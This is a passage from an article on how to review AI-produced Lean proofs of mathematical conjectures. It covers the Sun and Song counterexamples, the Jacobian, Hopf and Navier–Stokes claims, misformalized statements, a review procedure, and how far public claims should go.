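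The first concerns Sun's conjecture about the numbers 2^k − k. Suppose a(n) is how many of these numbers, taken in order, it takes to leave every remainder when divided by n. Sun conjectured that a(n) < 2(p − 1), where p is the nth prime. A Claude model disproved this at n = 550,172. The 550,172nd prime is about 8.17 million, so Sun's bound is about 16.3 million. But none of the first 17,135,926 numbers leaves the remainder 63,945, so a(n) is at least 17,135,927.

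This disproof is convincing because the conjecture fails by about 800,000. If the Lean statement had started from k = 0 or used the next prime by mistake, the numbers would change far too little to change the result. Anyone can also check the counterexample without Lean by writing a short program from the OEIS definition.

A disproof of a conjecture by Jianing Song needs more caution. An automorphism of a group is a rearrangement of its elements that preserves multiplication. According to the summary, one case of the conjecture is that any finite group with exactly 2,187 automorphisms has 729 elements. The model constructed a group with 729 elements and 2,187 automorphisms, then combined it with the two-element group. The result has 1,458 elements but still only 2,187 automorphisms, because the two-element group has only the trivial automorphism and 729 and 2 have no common factor. The same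 construction doubles the size of any odd-sized group without changing its number of automorphisms. If Song meant only groups of prime-power size, the question is still open. The proof cost $43, so a high cost doesn't guarantee that a model has solved the intended problem.

The most expensive proof in the table, at $130, establishes a congruence that Peter Bala conjectured for a sequence of factorial ratios. The proof assumes that these ratios are whole numbers, which the OEIS lists only as a conjecture. A reviewer should state this assumption when reporting the result, even though the proof may be most of the mathematical work.

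### Statements that existed before the proof

An existing formal statement can also help confirm a claim first made in prose. *Formal Conjectures* describes three recent such uses.

The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map from n-dimensional space to itself has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is a non-zero constant. Alpöge's counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions, which he said he found using Claude Fable 5. A formal proof in the DeepMind collection has confirmed the counterexample. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case needs its own proof or counterexample.

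An explicit map is relatively easy to check without Lean, because a computer can multiply out the determinant and verify, for example, that two points have the same image. The formal proof's main added benefit is connecting this calculation to a precise statement of the conjecture. The proof doesn't show how Alpöge found the map or how much Claude contributed.

The Hopf problem asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that complex coordinates can describe it and fit together smoothly. Alpöge announced that it does, and Alexeev published a formal proof, written for the collection's existing statement, in a separate repository. Because the proof is outside the collection, a reviewer should use a tool such as Comparator to check that the statement it proves matches the collection's. It doesn't matter whether the question requires the complex structure to be compatible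 with the sphere's usual smooth structure, because every smooth structure on the six-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the usual one. The formal proof confirms that a complex structure exists, but not every other claim in Alpöge's paper.

The case that the intended problem was solved is weaker for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid. Charles Fefferman's official description of the Clay Millennium Prize problem gives four alternatives, any one of which would solve it. Alternatives A and B say that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. C and D say that for some smooth initial flow and some smooth outside force, no smooth solution exists for all time. OpenAI announced a proof of C and D, by showing that a fluid under a force can develop infinite values in finite time. This doesn't contradict A or B, because it leaves open whether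 the same thing can happen without a force.

*Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI's Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes problem comes from the collection, with changes only to its imports, attributes, namespace and notation. These changes are probably harmless, but imports and notation can affect what a line of Lean means, so a reviewer should compare the compiled statements instead of the text. The paper says formal proofs confirmed the Jacobian and Hopf results. For Navier–Stokes, it describes OpenAI's announcement and the matching statement but reports no independent confirmation of the proof. A Lean check also doesn't provide the publication or general acceptance by mathematicians that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires before it awards a prize.

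In all three cases the result also existed in prose, which provides some protection against a misformalization. If a prover alone refutes a formal version of a famous conjecture, the first thing to suspect is a missing hypothesis. A separate argument in ordinary mathematics is unlikely to reach the same conclusion because of the same omission. However, a formal statement can be unfaithful even if it was written before the proof attempt. The Lean version of Problem 124 already existed when Alexeev gave it to Aristotle, and it contained an unintended hypothesis.

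### Whether spurious proofs do more good than harm

The maintainers of the DeepMind collection consider a proof of a faulty statement useful. *Formal Conjectures* argues that detecting a flawed statement is a valuable sign of reasoning ability, and that each correction lowers the error rate in later releases. Because of these corrections, Bloom also regularly clarifies the wording on his website, one of the original sources, which helps people who have never used Lean. For Problem 125 and Green's Problem 57, an unintended solution led to a better question, which was then solved.

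However, the benefit depends on somebody reading the proof. Otherwise, an accepted proof of a faulty statement only raises the score. The errors found this way are also mostly ones that make a problem easier, so finding no faults in the solved statements is little evidence that the unsolved ones are correct. Public claims also spread faster than their corrections, as happened with the announcement of Problem 124.

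The best solution is to record these proofs without counting them as solved problems. Moalla and colleagues did this when they listed short disproofs of misformalized statements separately from their eight solutions. This gives maintainers the same information and removes the incentive to search a benchmark for faulty statements. In the invented example with a 3% solve rate, the prover's report would list 25 corrections and about 28 solutions instead of 53 solutions.

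### A review procedure

The review needs at least two kinds of expertise. At least one reviewer should come from outside the team that ran the prover. A Lean expert runs the statement-matching checker, expands every definition in the statement, and notes where Lean's conventions, such as the one for division by zero, could matter. Before looking at the Lean version, a mathematician who knows the field reads the original source and writes down what a solution would have to prove. The two then compare the formal statement with that description.

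One of the reviewers also has to read the proof, at least closely enough to find the step that overcomes the known difficulty. For the five Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved, Bloom wrote informal explanations of the arguments on his website. If the person who posed the problem is alive, the reviewers should ask what they meant, as the team did with Green. Someone must separately search the literature before anyone calls the result new.

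Several signs should prompt a closer look:

- The proof depends on a boundary case, such as n = 1, an empty set or the zero polynomial.
- The hypotheses contradict each other, or no interesting object satisfies them.
- The proof is much shorter than existing proofs of weaker results.
- The proof never uses a hypothesis that specialists consider essential. This may mean that the result is stronger than expected, as with the extra hypothesis in Problem 124, but it may also mean that another part of the statement is wrong.
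- The counterexample relies on something the author could easily have meant to exclude.
- A small change to the statement, such as requiring n to be large, makes the proof fail.

After a proof succeeds, reviewers can check whether ambiguity in the original problem matters by writing the other plausible readings in Lean and giving them to the same prover. If the prover settles them all with the same answer, the ambiguity no longer matters. If the answers differ, the public claim has to specify which reading it refers to.

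The claim should also go no further than the evidence:

| What people have checked | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| The checker accepted a proof | "Lean accepts a proof of this formal statement," with a link to the exact version |
| An expert also compared the statement with the source | "This settles the problem under the following reading" |
| The proof covers a part or a variant | "This settles part (ii)" or "this settles a weaker variant" |
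| Someone also searched the literature | "We found no earlier solution as of this date" |
| The team published its prompts and logs | "The system worked without mathematical help from people" |
| Specialists studied the argument | A statement about how new or important its ideas are |

Reports should also separate discovering a proof from formalizing a known one. Jiang and colleagues describe LeanMarathon, a system that formalized seven theorems from two papers about four Erdős problems. One could report seven, four or two successes, depending on whether one counts theorems, problems or papers, but the system was translating results the papers already contained. On a community wiki that records AI work on Erdős problems, entries for formalization, collaboration with people and literature searches each outnumber those for AI working alone.

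A report should separate the formal theorem from what mathematicians have since inferred from its proof. For Problem 74, the Lean theorem establishes only that some function f tends to infinity slowly enough for three colours to suffice. Adamczewski and Bloom think the argument works for f(n) of about log n / log log n, but the kernel has not checked that rate. For Problem 1, the theorem shows that Erdős's conjecture is false, but not how large a counterexample must be. Adamczewski and Bloom believe a little more work could probably give an indication of the size, but that would be a new theorem with its own statement to check.
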